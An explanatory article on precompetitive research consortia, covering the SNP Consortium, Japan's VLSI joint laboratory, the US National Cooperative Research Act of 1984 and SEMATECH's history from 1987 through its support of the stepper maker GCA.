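# Precompetitive research consortia in pharmaceuticals and semiconductors

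## What precompetitive research is and why rivals share it

Precompetitive research is research whose results rival firms agree to share because they expect to compete on what they later build from it. The SNP Consortium, founded in 1999, is a simple example. Ten of the world's largest drug companies wanted a map of the places where one person's DNA differs from another's by a single letter (single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs) to help researchers look for genes involved in disease. They funded one map together with two technology companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) describes the terms. Each of the ten drug companies reportedly put in $3 million. The consortium put its map in public databases, and members got no early access to the data. They remained free to patent tests and drugs they developed with the map's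 help, and they meant to compete on those products. By 2001 researchers had located 1.4 million SNPs, helped by a large amount of data from the publicly funded Human Genome Project.

Chip makers had been doing something similar for longer. Competing Japanese firms opened a shared laboratory in 1976, and American firms responded in 1987 with SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. A consortium is an organisation or contract through which several bodies fund and steer research together. Since 2023, people concerned with AI safety have proposed that rival AI developers similarly share alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend.

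### A word without a fixed meaning

Contreras and Vertinsky, who are law professors, reviewed the drug industry's publications and US government policy papers and found no single accepted definition of "precompetitive", so a project's stage of research does not settle whether it qualifies. Some writers define the word by the type of work, such as collecting genome data or building research tools. Others define it by a requirement that the results become public, or by the presence of universities and government agencies among the partners. Contreras and Vertinsky conclude that the industry has come to treat the term's boundaries as "an industry choice rather than an objective standard".

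The same knowledge can therefore fall on different sides of the line between what members share and what they keep private. The Institute of Medicine, then the medical arm of the US National Academies, recorded an example in its workshop report *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011). Marcia Eisenberg of LabCorp, a large American medical testing company, explained that testing companies often use the same technologies, so they distinguish themselves by their procedures for running tests. Their lawyers guard those procedures closely. A drug company that runs the same test in its research has much less to lose by publishing its procedure. Similarly, drug companies may regard a research instrument as a common tool, but it is a product for the firm that sells it.

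The term "precompetitive" has no formal status in US antitrust law. Contreras and Vertinsky could find no US statute, regulation, agency guidance or court decision that had recognised it or tried to define it. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 limits the damages firms can face over a joint research venture if they have given public notice of it, but regulators still assess how an agreement affects competition, however early the research is.

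Trade law once contained a definition. Governments sometimes retaliate against other countries' research subsidies with countervailing duties, which are extra import tariffs meant to cancel out a subsidy. In 1994 the countries founding the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to shelter some research grants from retaliation, so they had to define which grants qualified. Article 8 of the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* protected grants that covered up to 75 per cent of the cost of "industrial research" and up to 50 per cent of the cost of "pre-competitive development activity". For a programme spanning both, the ceiling was the average of the two, 62.5 per cent. Industrial research meant a planned search for new knowledge that might be useful in products or processes. Pre-competitive development activity was the next stage, in which research findings were turned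 into a plan, blueprint or design, up to and including a first prototype "which would not be capable of commercial use". Pilot projects counted only if they could not be converted to commercial use, and routine improvements to existing products did not count.

This test is clear, but it differs from how companies use the word. The definition doesn't mention sharing, so a firm building a prototype alone and in secret could qualify. It also covers only work that comes after industrial research, the stage where the SNP map would probably have been classed.

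The 1994 agreement made the provision temporary, and members had to decide whether to extend it before the end of 1999. According to *Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry (METI), some developing countries would accept an extension only if they received additional preferences, while developed countries wanted one without that condition. They reached no consensus, and the article lapsed after five years. Since then, research grants aimed at particular firms or industries have been open to countervailing duties like any other specific subsidy. The African Group at the WTO wants Article 8 back, and Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, reports that the group considers the old ceilings too low for the cost of decarbonising industry.

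### What rivals gain by sharing, and what they risk

Rivals usually learn something from a firm's research by reading its patents, taking its products apart and hiring its staff. Economists call the benefit to firms that did not pay for the research a spillover. Society gains from spillovers, but they weaken a firm's incentive to do research because it pays the whole cost and collects only part of the return.

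When firms keep research to themselves, each pays to discover the same thing. If ten firms each run the same $10 million project, the industry spends $100 million to learn what it could have learned for $10 million. In the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011), William Spencer, a former head of SEMATECH, recalled that the main thing its members learned about one another was that they had been working independently on the same problems. He said that solving those problems jointly through SEMATECH saved a great deal of time and money.

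Firms can respond by coordinating how much each spends or by sharing what each finds. People often confuse the two, but Flamm and Wang carefully distinguish them in *SEMATECH Revisited*.

Coordination means that the firms jointly commit to research budgets, and it requires no exchange of results. What it does to the amount of research depends on the spillovers. Where these are large, each firm acting alone spends too little, because so much of the benefit goes to its rivals, and a joint commitment pushes spending up. Where they are small, a firm's research serves largely to win sales from its rivals, and firms that set their budgets together will tend to call off the race and spend less. That possibility is a good reason for antitrust authorities to take an interest in research agreements long before there is a product to sell. (Economists have built formal models of both cases.)

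Sharing findings can benefit firms even when nothing leaks, because it removes duplicated work. Total research spending may fall as a result, but Flamm and Wang show how it could also rise. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose two firms must each complete the same $60 million of groundwork before starting on their own products. Each product costs another $30 million to develop and will bring in $80 million. Alone, each firm would lose $10 million, so neither begins. If they split the groundwork, each spends $60 million in total and makes a $20 million profit, so both products go ahead. The argument holds only if the products are different enough not to take many sales from each other.

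Real consortia mix the two. SEMATECH's members funded a set of common projects and shared the results, but they also ran other projects in-house and kept those as secret as they could.

The constant risk is free riding, which means using shared results while contributing little or nothing. Spencer remembered an engineer who arrived at SEMATECH with instructions from her employer to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". Those instructions make sense for any one company, but if every company follows them, nobody shares anything. The SNP Consortium was even more exposed to free riding, because drug companies that paid nothing got the same map on the same day as those that paid. Ten companies still contributed $3 million each to the $45 million project. The price was low for what it bought, and the founders also wanted the data public before anyone could patent it and charge them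 for using it. When firms fear that someone else will own something they all need, free riding is a smaller obstacle than one would expect from theory alone.

Free riding also has a natural limit, because shared results are of little use to a firm that has no researchers of its own. A report on a new way of etching silicon leaves out most of the small adjustments that made it work. People who have tried something similar can judge whether the result is sound, guess at what is missing and adapt it to their own factory. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity, and a firm maintains it by doing its own research. This fits Spencer's account that the members who did well out of SEMATECH sent their best people, who came back knowing more, and rewarded them on their return so that competitors did not hire them away. However, Aidan Power of the drug company Pfizer told the Institute of Medicine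 workshop that Pfizer had decided to cut its internal infrastructure to free up money for consortia. Up to a point, such cuts only save money on duplicated work, but deeper cuts lose the company the people who could have used what the consortium finds.

### What the members have to settle

Arrangements called precompetitive vary widely. Slides from the National Academies list eight models, among them open-source projects, industry consortia, prizes and "virtual pharma companies". Whatever the form, the partners have to settle much the same questions before they start, and this is slow. Power remarked that "the political science precedes the real science" and said that two American drug consortia had each taken at least 18 months to get started.

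Consortia begin by deciding what to share. Some try to define a precompetitive field in advance. Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between drug companies and the European Union, found a more practical method, which a participant describes in the Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011). Companies propose research topics, and academic groups then offer to work on them. A topic counts as precompetitive if the companies are willing to propose it, so they don't need a general definition.

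Ownership is harder to settle. Contracts usually distinguish background, which a partner owned before the project, from results, which the project produces. Suppose a company contributes a collection of compounds and the consortium discovers that one of them blocks a protein involved in cancer. The discovery is a result, but the other members can do little with it unless they can also use the compound, which is background. So the contract has to state whether they receive a licence to use the compound, and whether it covers only research or also products for sale. Companies withhold their best material if the terms are too generous, but terms that are too strict leave the members with results they cannot use.

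There are three main ways to handle the results. The owner can patent an invention, which requires publishing how it works in return for the right to stop others from using it, usually for 20 years from the application. The owner can keep it as a trade secret, which costs little but protects it only while it stays secret. Or the members can publish, which lets everyone use the result and prevents others from patenting it later, because a patent requires something new. Patents are expensive to obtain and uphold, and Power said that Pfizer could no longer afford its old habit of patenting everything. But companies still insist on patents for some results. When participants at the workshop discussed sharing drug research up to the first evidence that a compound works in patients, Stephen Eck of the drug company Eli Lilly objected that a successful compound would immediately become generic, free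 for any manufacturer to copy, and nobody would then pay for the large final trials. This is about the firmest limit on sharing in the drug industry, because whoever funds the remaining stages must expect to earn back their cost.

Cash contributions are easy to count, and a consortium can require the same sum from every member. Members may also contribute in kind, giving staff time, data, compounds or equipment instead of cash. SEMATECH's members sent assignees, employees who worked at the consortium for a fixed period. The Institute of Medicine's *Frameworks for Collaboration* (2011) describes a medical consortium that industry largely funded, while the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, supplied samples and other support. Blood samples are hard to value against cash, and the comparison is harder when a new member joins late with less to offer than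 the founders gave. Power raised this last case and had no ready answer.

A consortium's membership rules depend on its purpose. The SNP Consortium was open to anyone who met its financial and other requirements. SEMATECH, which the US government half funded to strengthen American industry, turned away the Japanese chip maker NEC in 1988 even though NEC had a factory in the United States. Cooperation between rivals that make the same product is called horizontal, and cooperation between firms and their suppliers or customers is called vertical. Vertical cooperation is usually easier because a supplier gains when its customer does well. Universities bring expertise, but their goals differ from those of companies. In the medical consortium just mentioned, one participant complained that "the academics are looking for papers, the industry reps are looking for products".

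Finally, the members decide when outsiders get access. They can release results at once, hold them for a period, sell them to non-members or never release them. A head start gives firms a reason to join and pay. But excluded competitors may challenge the arrangement in court under antitrust law, and other scientists have to wait longer to check the work and build on it.

### Making a chip and developing a drug

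A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, the tiny switches that make up memory and processors. Designers draw the circuit, and the factory builds it in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon large enough to yield many chips. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material and project a pattern onto it, a step called lithography. Etching machines then cut away material along the pattern, and other machines add impurities that change how the silicon conducts. After many such rounds, the maker tests the chips, cuts the wafer apart and packages each chip with its electrical connections. Chip companies buy most of their machines, wafers and chemicals from specialised suppliers that also sell to their rivals. Each company keeps its designs and the exact settings of its production line to itself. A change such as a move to larger wafers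 forces nearly every supplier to rebuild its machines at about the same time, which costs more than any single chip maker wants to pay.

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the drug is meant to act on. To learn what the protein does, biologists may use a chemical probe, a well-tested small molecule that blocks or activates that one protein. Chemists then test large collections of compounds against the target and modify the promising ones until they have a candidate that is potent and seems safe in cells and animals. Trials in people have three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose in a small group, phase II looks for the first evidence that the drug works in patients, and phase III compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in many more patients. Throughout this process, researchers rely on biomarkers, measurable signs such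 as a protein level in the blood, to tell whether a disease is progressing or a drug is having an effect. After the trials, a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether the company may sell the drug. Most candidates fail. At ten large companies between 1991 and 2000, about 11 per cent of the compounds that entered human trials reached registration, according to a 2004 analysis cited in a National Academies workshop summary. Many fail because the target matters less to the disease than expected, and rival companies working on the same target can each pay to find that out.

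## Japan's shared chip laboratory and the change in American antitrust law, 1976 to 1987

In 1974, under pressure from the United States, Japan fully opened its market to imported chips, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Soon afterwards, Japanese companies heard rumours that IBM, the dominant American computer maker, would release a new generation of computers by 1980. These would use very large scale integration (VLSI), which puts far more transistors on each chip.

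*From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) uses interviews with participants and internal records to describe Japan's response. In 1975, politicians in the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for a single laboratory because they worried that Japan had too many computer makers to compete with IBM. The companies objected because they wanted subsidies that left them free to pursue their own plans. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also doubted that such a large joint effort would work. The companies gave in because they would otherwise have lost the subsidies.

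*Government-Promoted Collective Research and Development in Japan* (Hane 1990) traces Japan's research associations to a 1961 law that let MITI organise them, reportedly on a British model. Members could deduct everything they spent on running an association and write off three quarters of the cost of research equipment in three years. About forty associations existed by the mid-1970s, but none had put its members' researchers in one laboratory.

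### What the five companies shared

The VLSI Technology Research Association ran from March 1976 to March 1980. Its members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, all of which made both chips and computers. They spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million), including 30 billion yen in interest-free government loans. METI, MITI's successor ministry, gives figures of 73 billion and 29 billion yen. If the companies repaid the loans in full, the subsidy was only the interest they saved.

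About 100 researchers worked in the joint laboratory, in a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki. The companies had argued for half a year about where to put it. Two other laboratories worked on what the association called applied technology, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other for NEC and Toshiba. They were scattered among the companies' own sites and exchanged little information. Sakakibara does not say how the budget was split, but researchers at the joint laboratory filed about half of the association's more than 1,000 patent applications. That share is at best a rough guide to the split, since basic and applied research do not yield patents at the same rate.

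The joint laboratory was limited to "common and basic technology", and the members took about a year to agree on what that meant. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the association, recalled that the companies did not hide their hostility or their selfish aims. The laboratory's director, Yasuo Tarui, came from a government research institute. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, Tarui looked for problems that all five companies had and left out design techniques close to their products. Three of the six research teams worked on drawing finer patterns on silicon. The other three studied silicon crystals, processing, and testing and devices. Every team was concerned with wafer warping, which causes trouble for chip makers whatever circuits they print.

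Tarui picked the researchers and asked their employers to lend them. Every team included people from more than one company, although most of the Toshiba-led team came from Toshiba. The laboratory held meetings once or twice a month to discuss new results, circulated written reports, and opened every room to all the researchers on Saturdays. Nebashi spent many evenings drinking with the researchers to hear their complaints, and some participants called this "management by whisky". The companies continued to evaluate their own staff, which Nebashi preferred because researchers who felt cut off from their employers would be less willing to cooperate.

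Sakakibara reports that 16 per cent of the patent applications named inventors from different companies and 58 per cent had a single applicant. Tarui acknowledged that 16 per cent might look low but considered it a sign of real interaction. The association owned the patents, and American companies complained that they could not use them. In January 1980 MITI announced that American companies could license all of them.

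By the end of the project, the researchers had built three kinds of machine that used electron beams to draw circuit patterns in lines a thousandth of a millimetre wide or less. They had also worked out how carbon and oxygen affect the quality of silicon. About fifty other companies, including Canon and Olympus, helped build experimental machines. Foreign suppliers held 70 to 80 per cent of Japan's market for chip-making equipment in the project's first years, and about 50 per cent by 1980.

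### How much of Japan's success the project explains

METI links the project to the growth of Japan's share of the world semiconductor market from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988. But that period starts before the project and ends eight years after it, so the growth also includes the effect of everything else the companies did. METI says products using the project's results brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen over the five years from 1983. The National Academies also concluded that the project helped bring Japanese producers to the forefront within a few years. METI estimates that government subsidies to the five companies and the association between 1973 and 1984 were worth at most 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the companies' sales.

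The joint laboratory is only one of the explanations offered for how Japan caught up in semiconductors. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, note that Japan's progress was credited to both the VLSI project and parallel projects sponsored by NTT, the state-owned telephone company. *Interfirm Cooperation in Japan's Integrated Circuit Industry, 1960s–1970s* (2013), which draws on interviews at NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu, emphasises the chips that these firms developed with their customers, the makers of calculators and communications equipment. This vertical cooperation began before the joint laboratory opened.

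The budget was also modest by American standards. Mark Shepherd, the head of the American chip maker Texas Instruments, said his company could afford to spend that much alone and did. The association expected electron beams or X-rays to replace light in printing the finest circuits, and the project's best-known machines were meant for that change, but light was still the usual method in 1987. If the project helped Japanese companies win the memory market, its work on silicon, testing and equipment probably mattered more than its work on printing chips with electron beams.

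The project probably sped up companies that were already investing heavily, but nobody can observe how they would have done without it. Economists later tested the effects of Japanese consortia statistically, but American companies and politicians acted without waiting for the question to be settled.

### American companies pay universities

By 1978 *Fortune* was writing about Japanese spies in Silicon Valley, and Congress held hearings on the industry that year and the next. Gresser (1980), in a study for Congress, recalled that a trade war had seemed imminent. American companies accused Japanese firms of using government help to develop memory chips and then selling them abroad below cost (dumping). *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* (Issues in Science and Technology) recounts that the American companies formed the Semiconductor Industry Association in response.

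In 1982 this association set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation, through which chip companies jointly funded university research. Warren's *Semiconductor Research Corporation* names Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, among those behind it. The corporation's chairman, IBM vice president Erich Bloch, told a congressional hearing in 1983 that research was becoming more complex and took more capital and time, while trained people were scarce, so some of it was more than a single company could afford.

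In *New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described problems at universities. Their laboratories had needed an estimated $200 million of new instruments in 1970 and more than $1 billion a decade later. Companies were also hiring away the faculty and advanced students who would have trained the industry's next engineers. The corporation could fund research that also trained graduates for its members to hire.

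Sharing was easier in the corporation than in Kawasaki because members contributed money to work done by outsiders, and none of them had to show a rival how its own factory ran. The corporation started with industry money, and the government joined in 1986 with a $1.2 million grant from the National Science Foundation (1986).

### The National Cooperative Research Act

The Semiconductor Research Corporation was two years old when Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in October 1984, so antitrust law did not forbid all joint research. Perception was part of the problem. Congress found in 1993 that companies may have mistakenly believed that the antitrust laws hindered useful cooperation. Such a belief could still keep a company out of a joint project, especially when losing a lawsuit would mean paying three times the damage it had done.

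The Act dealt with this fear in two main ways. First, it changed how courts could judge joint research ventures. American courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, without asking whether they harmed competition. The Act ruled this out for joint research ventures and required courts to apply the "rule of reason", which means weighing all the effects on competition. If four chip makers developed an etching process together, for example, a court would consider how many other groups were working on similar processes, whether the four had given up competing research of their own, and whether the project was likely to produce something they could not have achieved separately. The Act told courts to consider competition in research as well as in products, so a venture that companies used to slow down their research together could still be illegal.

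The Act also reduced the damages that members of a joint research venture could owe. A company that wins a private antitrust suit can normally recover three times its loss, but against a venture that had notified the government, it could recover only its actual loss, usually with interest, plus its legal costs. If a suit was frivolous or brought in bad faith, the plaintiff had to pay the defendants' legal costs.

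Notification was voluntary, but members got the limit on damages only if they filed. They had 90 days from signing their agreement to tell the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission who was taking part and what the venture was for. One of the two agencies then published a short notice, normally within 30 days, and kept the rest of the filing confidential. The venture had to report any change in membership within 90 days to keep its protection. The limit applied only to conduct within the scope of the notification. Filing did not mean that the agencies had approved the venture, and neither side could use the agencies' response as evidence in an antitrust suit. The rule of reason applied whether or not a venture had filed.

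The Act covered theoretical work, experiments, the exchange of research findings, and the building and testing of prototypes. Members could keep their results secret, patent them and license them. The following activities, however, fell outside its protection:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, prices or marketing that the research did not reasonably require
- agreeing on who would make or sell which products, apart from the patents and trade secrets that came out of the venture
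- restricting what members did with inventions made elsewhere, or what other research they carried out, unless this was reasonably needed to stop someone misusing the venture's information

These activities were not automatically illegal, but members who engaged in them faced the ordinary antitrust rules and triple damages. WTO members drew a similar boundary for research subsidies ten years later, between prototypes and commercial products. Congress extended the Act to some joint production in 1993.

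The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development* describes the Act as a response to the VLSI project's effectiveness. If so, Congress copied only part of the model, because the Act provided no funding. Ham and colleagues count more than 575 consortia registered under the Act by the end of 1995, in industries from cars to telecommunications.

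### The loss of the memory market and the request for public money

Meanwhile, American chip makers were losing market share. The Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, reported figures in *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* for "merchant" producers, which sell chips to other companies. The figures left out firms such as IBM that made chips only for their own machines. Between 1975 and 1986, the American share of the merchant market fell from nearly 60 per cent to an estimated 45 per cent or a little less, while Japan's grew from 20 per cent to slightly more than 45 per cent.

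The change was far greater in dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard memory chip in computers. In just over a decade, American merchant producers' share of the market fell from almost 100 per cent to less than 5 per cent. DRAMs sold in huge numbers and were the hardest chips to make competitively, so companies used them to develop manufacturing methods that they later applied to other chips. A new generation appeared about every two and a half years, and a six-month delay in releasing one could decide who won the market.

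The board regarded Japan's mix of joint basic research and fierce competition in products as a major reason for its success, but not the only one. It also found that Japanese companies had put about 35 per cent of their sales into plant and equipment and about 13 per cent into research, against 20 and 10 per cent at American merchant producers. They were larger and more diversified, so they could keep investing through a downturn. A research consortium could do little about most of these differences.

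The case for public money rested on defence. American forces relied on better electronics, and therefore on leading-edge chips, to offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers. Staying ahead in chips required mass production, which only the commercial market could support, because the Defense Department bought less than 10 per cent of the world's chips by value. The board argued that if commercial production moved abroad, the technology would follow and the military would depend on foreign suppliers.

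Its main recommendation was an institute for semiconductor manufacturing, run by a consortium of American-owned companies. Industry would provide about $250 million to set it up, and the Defense Department would pay about $200 million a year for five years. The institute would develop manufacturing methods, partly with staff on loan from the members, and sell a limited number of chips to prove that its methods worked at low cost. The 1984 Act probably would not have protected those sales.

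*Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, a March 1987 newspaper article by McCarten, put the total cost of the board's proposals at $2 billion over five years. McCarten, an analyst at a research organisation critical of military spending, accepted that dependence on foreign chips was dangerous but thought the Pentagon was the wrong body to rescue the industry.

By September 1987 Congress was considering a request to fund SEMATECH, a six-year consortium with a budget of $1.5 billion. The federal government would contribute about $100 million a year, half of what the board had proposed, and each member would manufacture its own chips for sale. Webre (1987) assessed the plan for the Congressional Budget Office in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*. Webre's economic argument for a subsidy was that companies spent too little on manufacturing research because rivals could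 easily copy a better method, and preferred to spend on new chip designs that they could protect. SEMATECH would raise American spending on commercial manufacturing research by about a third. Webre considered the benefit to defence less direct, because better factories would not guarantee that chip makers found military orders worth taking.

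## SEMATECH with government money, 1987 to 1996

Congress approved funding for SEMATECH in December 1987, four months after the companies incorporated it. The Defense Department would match the members' contributions with up to $100 million a year for five years, which gave the consortium an annual budget of about $200 million. Its 14 members accounted for about 80 per cent of American chip production. They included IBM and the telephone company AT&T, which made chips mainly for their own equipment.

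SEMATECH's by-laws barred it from selling chips, although early plans had included making memory chips for sale. According to *DRAM Scam*, a hostile 1992 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the remaining American memory makers did not want a new competitor, and IBM feared having to buy the chips if nobody else would. The ban kept SEMATECH from competing with its members, but it also meant that SEMATECH could not learn as chip makers usually do, by producing chips in large volumes and correcting what goes wrong.

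### Who ran SEMATECH and who paid

Executives from the member companies controlled the board, on which an association of about 140 equipment and materials suppliers had one vote. DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, sent a non-voting official to board meetings. The board chose the chief executive, and a committee of senior technical people from the member companies set research priorities. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the government paid through grants because ordinary defence contracts would have tied SEMATECH to a fixed programme of work.

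DARPA still had influence because it released the money. Before doing so in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to promise to write a detailed operating plan and to spend at least a fifth of the budget on research elsewhere, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO (then the General Accounting Office). DARPA also pressed the members to find a chief executive. This proved very hard, but they eventually got Robert Noyce of Intel. Noyce died in 1990, and William Spencer took over.

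Each member paid dues of 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, 1996). A company with $50 million in sales therefore paid $1 million, or 2 per cent of sales, while a company with $3 billion in sales paid $15 million, or 0.5 per cent. American companies that sold chips were spending about 12 per cent of their sales on research, so at that rate the dues would have taken about a sixth of the small company's research budget and a twenty-fourth of the large one's.

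Small companies also found it harder to spare their best engineers for a year or more, and they doubted they would have much say in the research. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers that had not joined, including Cypress Semiconductor, and most said cost was the main reason. Their companies had benefited only slightly, if at all, from SEMATECH, although half the executives thought it was doing the American industry at least a moderate amount of good. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small companies access to parts of the programme.

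About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were assignees from member companies, who stayed for between six and 30 months. In March 1991 one member had two assignees there and another had 38, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991). Five of the seven member executives GAO interviewed that year considered assignees the best way to get results back to their companies, ahead of written reports and workshops. An assignee in the lithography programme, for example, also had to make sure that members interested in lithography knew its results.

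Many assignees had never managed a budget, and some brought pet projects from their employers that had little to do with SEMATECH's plans. CSIS reports that SEMATECH set up an investment council to stop managers from competing to control its contracts.

### From shared processes to shared suppliers

SEMATECH's original plan was to build a complete chip factory in Austin, Texas, develop advanced manufacturing methods there and pass them on to its members. Engineers measured progress by the width of a chip's finest lines. SEMATECH planned to go from 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to 0.5 and then 0.35, and it promised to put American manufacturers back in the lead by the end of 1992. It built the factory in 32 weeks. IBM donated the process for its latest memory chip, and AT&T donated a process for another kind of memory. With these processes, SEMATECH reached 0.8 microns in 1989,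 three years after some companies had started selling such chips.

*Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* (Webre, 1990) explains that IBM and AT&T could share knowledge more freely because they earned their profits from computers and telecommunications, and IBM bought so many chips that it gained whenever its suppliers improved. Companies that made their money selling chips did not want to share the process knowledge on which their success in the market depended. Ham and colleagues consider this reluctance the main reason SEMATECH changed course in its second year.

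Some of the knowledge would also have been hard to reuse. IBM was already making chips with 0.8-micron lines, while the finest lines at Rockwell, another member, were 1.8 microns wide. By the time Rockwell reached 0.8 microns, a method developed in 1989 would be out of date. Gordon Moore, who founded Intel with Noyce, gave further reasons in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. Members disagreed about what SEMATECH was for, because some had joined to receive the next generation of technology and others to do joint research on manufacturing. They also found they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. T.J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress and SEMATECH's most vocal critic, had said so from the start.

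Noyce gave a different explanation, that the equipment suppliers were in much worse shape than anyone had realised. An internal study in 1989 found that members expected to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. Webre was sceptical, because another survey suggested that American suppliers would keep more than 70 per cent of most equipment markets. The two findings are compatible, since Japanese suppliers were strongest in the newest factories and in lithography. The suppliers were in real trouble, but the members could also agree on helping them, because they used largely the same machines, even if they used them differently.

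SEMATECH had originally planned to spend more than 80 per cent of its budget in-house, but it quickly shifted money to projects with equipment makers. Spending on these projects rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, or 56 per cent of that year's $233 million budget. (GAO puts all outside research that year at 48 per cent, so it must have counted differently.) SEMATECH also cut spending on equipment for its own production lines from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. It dropped its work on testing, assembly and packaging, and by 1992 it was using only about 60 per cent of its factory's capacity.

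SEMATECH spent $990 million between 1988 and 1992, including $349 million on building and running its facilities, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). GAO thought that a better initial study of suppliers might have led SEMATECH to build a cheaper facility for testing individual machines instead of a factory.

SEMATECH signed two kinds of contract with suppliers, one to improve machines already on sale and the other to develop new ones. It typically paid a quarter to a third of the cost of a development project. The supplier paid the rest and owned the technology, but it might have to return SEMATECH's money if it failed to deliver or was bought by a foreign company. Because suppliers had to risk their own money, they had a reason to concentrate on machines that would sell. Suppliers worried that their secrets would leak to one another, so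 SEMATECH moved most of these projects from Austin to the suppliers' own sites.

Each chip maker now kept its own process private, while improvements to the machines they all used were shared. Webre noticed that equipment research did little to alter competition between members but directly affected competition between suppliers, because SEMATECH chose which suppliers to fund. Some small suppliers also reported that chip makers had become less willing to pay for research outside SEMATECH.

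Members got some of their contributions back. SEMATECH bought new machines and lent them to members, who tested them and could later buy them at a discount. Reason describes one case, from court documents that Rodgers had seen, in which Intel received the free use of a $1.5 million etching machine, $700,000 towards installing it and $1.2 million for evaluating it. The total of $3.4 million equalled 23 per cent of Intel's annual dues. Some members also recovered part of their contributions by including them in the overheads they charged on federal contracts, though GAO later found this was not a major problem. The government's share of the cost was therefore probably higher than the accounts showed.

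### Comparing factories without naming them

The members still found ways to learn about manufacturing from each other. In blind benchmarking, each company reported about 50 measures of its performance, and SEMATECH circulated the results without names. Each company could see how its results compared with the others', but not which company had reported which figures. CSIS describes one member that discovered it was paying more for electricity than any of the others and used the figures to negotiate a lower price.

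Members could see from blind benchmarking where they were behind, but they had to talk to each other to learn how the leader did better. SEMATECH set up a council to share good manufacturing practice, and by the early 1990s it was holding more than 200 meetings a year on chip manufacturing. When one member found that pumps used most of the power in a particular machine, a joint team worked out which pumps could idle and asked the machine's maker to adjust them. Members also told GAO that they had often been guarding similar trade secrets and so lost little by sharing them.

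### The members' head start

SEMATECH's original rules let only members license its knowledge for two years, after which other American companies could license it for a nominal royalty. The rules also made suppliers wait one year before selling non-members equipment developed with SEMATECH's help, a restriction known as the holdback.

Rodgers found out about the holdback by accident. In 1989 engineers from Cypress visited Westech, which made machines for polishing wafers, and noticed one in a back room. Westech would not let them see it, and its managers gave evasive answers. A year later Rodgers, as an expert witness in a tax dispute between SEMATECH and the local county, read the contract that required Westech to keep the machine from non-members. A SEMATECH spokesman defended the arrangement, saying that members had paid $100 million for new technology and should have the first chance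 to use it.

The holdback rewarded members fairly for paying dues, but it hurt the suppliers that SEMATECH was now trying to save. They needed as many customers as possible to recover their development costs, and Japan alone bought 42 per cent of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991. SEMATECH ended the holdback that year, so suppliers could sell a machine to anyone once it was ready, including the members' Japanese competitors. Members kept the right to order and receive new machines first, a lead that Irwin and Klenow put at six to nine months.

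SEMATECH also gave up the two-year exclusive licence. Its reasons are less clear, but suppliers generally owned the results of their own projects, so SEMATECH probably had less to license.

These changes made free riding easier. The president of VLSI Research, a firm that tracked the chip industry, warned that free riding would become a problem unless members received specific benefits. Spencer and the economist Peter Grindley argued instead that the public should pay part of the cost because every American company could buy the improved equipment.

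### GCA and the attempt to save American lithography

SEMATECH's largest research effort was in lithography. Between 1988 and 1992 it spent $145 million, mainly on two American makers of steppers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. A stepper is a lithography machine that exposes a wafer one small area at a time. GCA had dominated the stepper market in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but Nikon, a Japanese company, overtook it technologically. By 1991 Japanese companies had more than 80 per cent of the world market.

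SEMATECH paid GCA to improve an existing stepper and to develop a new one, the XLS. It also planned to buy 16 GCA machines and lend them to its members. Webre questioned this plan because the money could have paid for developing new equipment. SEMATECH's officers replied that members would probably never adopt GCA's technology unless they had tried it in their own factories.

In early 1991 the XLS was behind schedule and still had lens problems. Three of the seven executives who spoke to GAO feared that it would arrive too late to sell. Three others said that SEMATECH had at least given GCA a chance it had not had before. By July 1992 the prospects looked better. GAO reported that both American companies had closed the technical gap with Japan and that Digital Equipment, a SEMATECH member, would use the XLS in its new factory. At least two other members had bought a more advanced version.

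GCA eventually closed despite SEMATECH's investment, which CSIS puts at $75 million and calls perhaps the consortium's biggest failure. One executive had said in 1991 that nobody should expect GCA to win back its market share quickly, since Nikon had needed ten years to take a significant part of it. SEMATECH could pay for a better machine and let its members try it, but they had no obligation to buy it.

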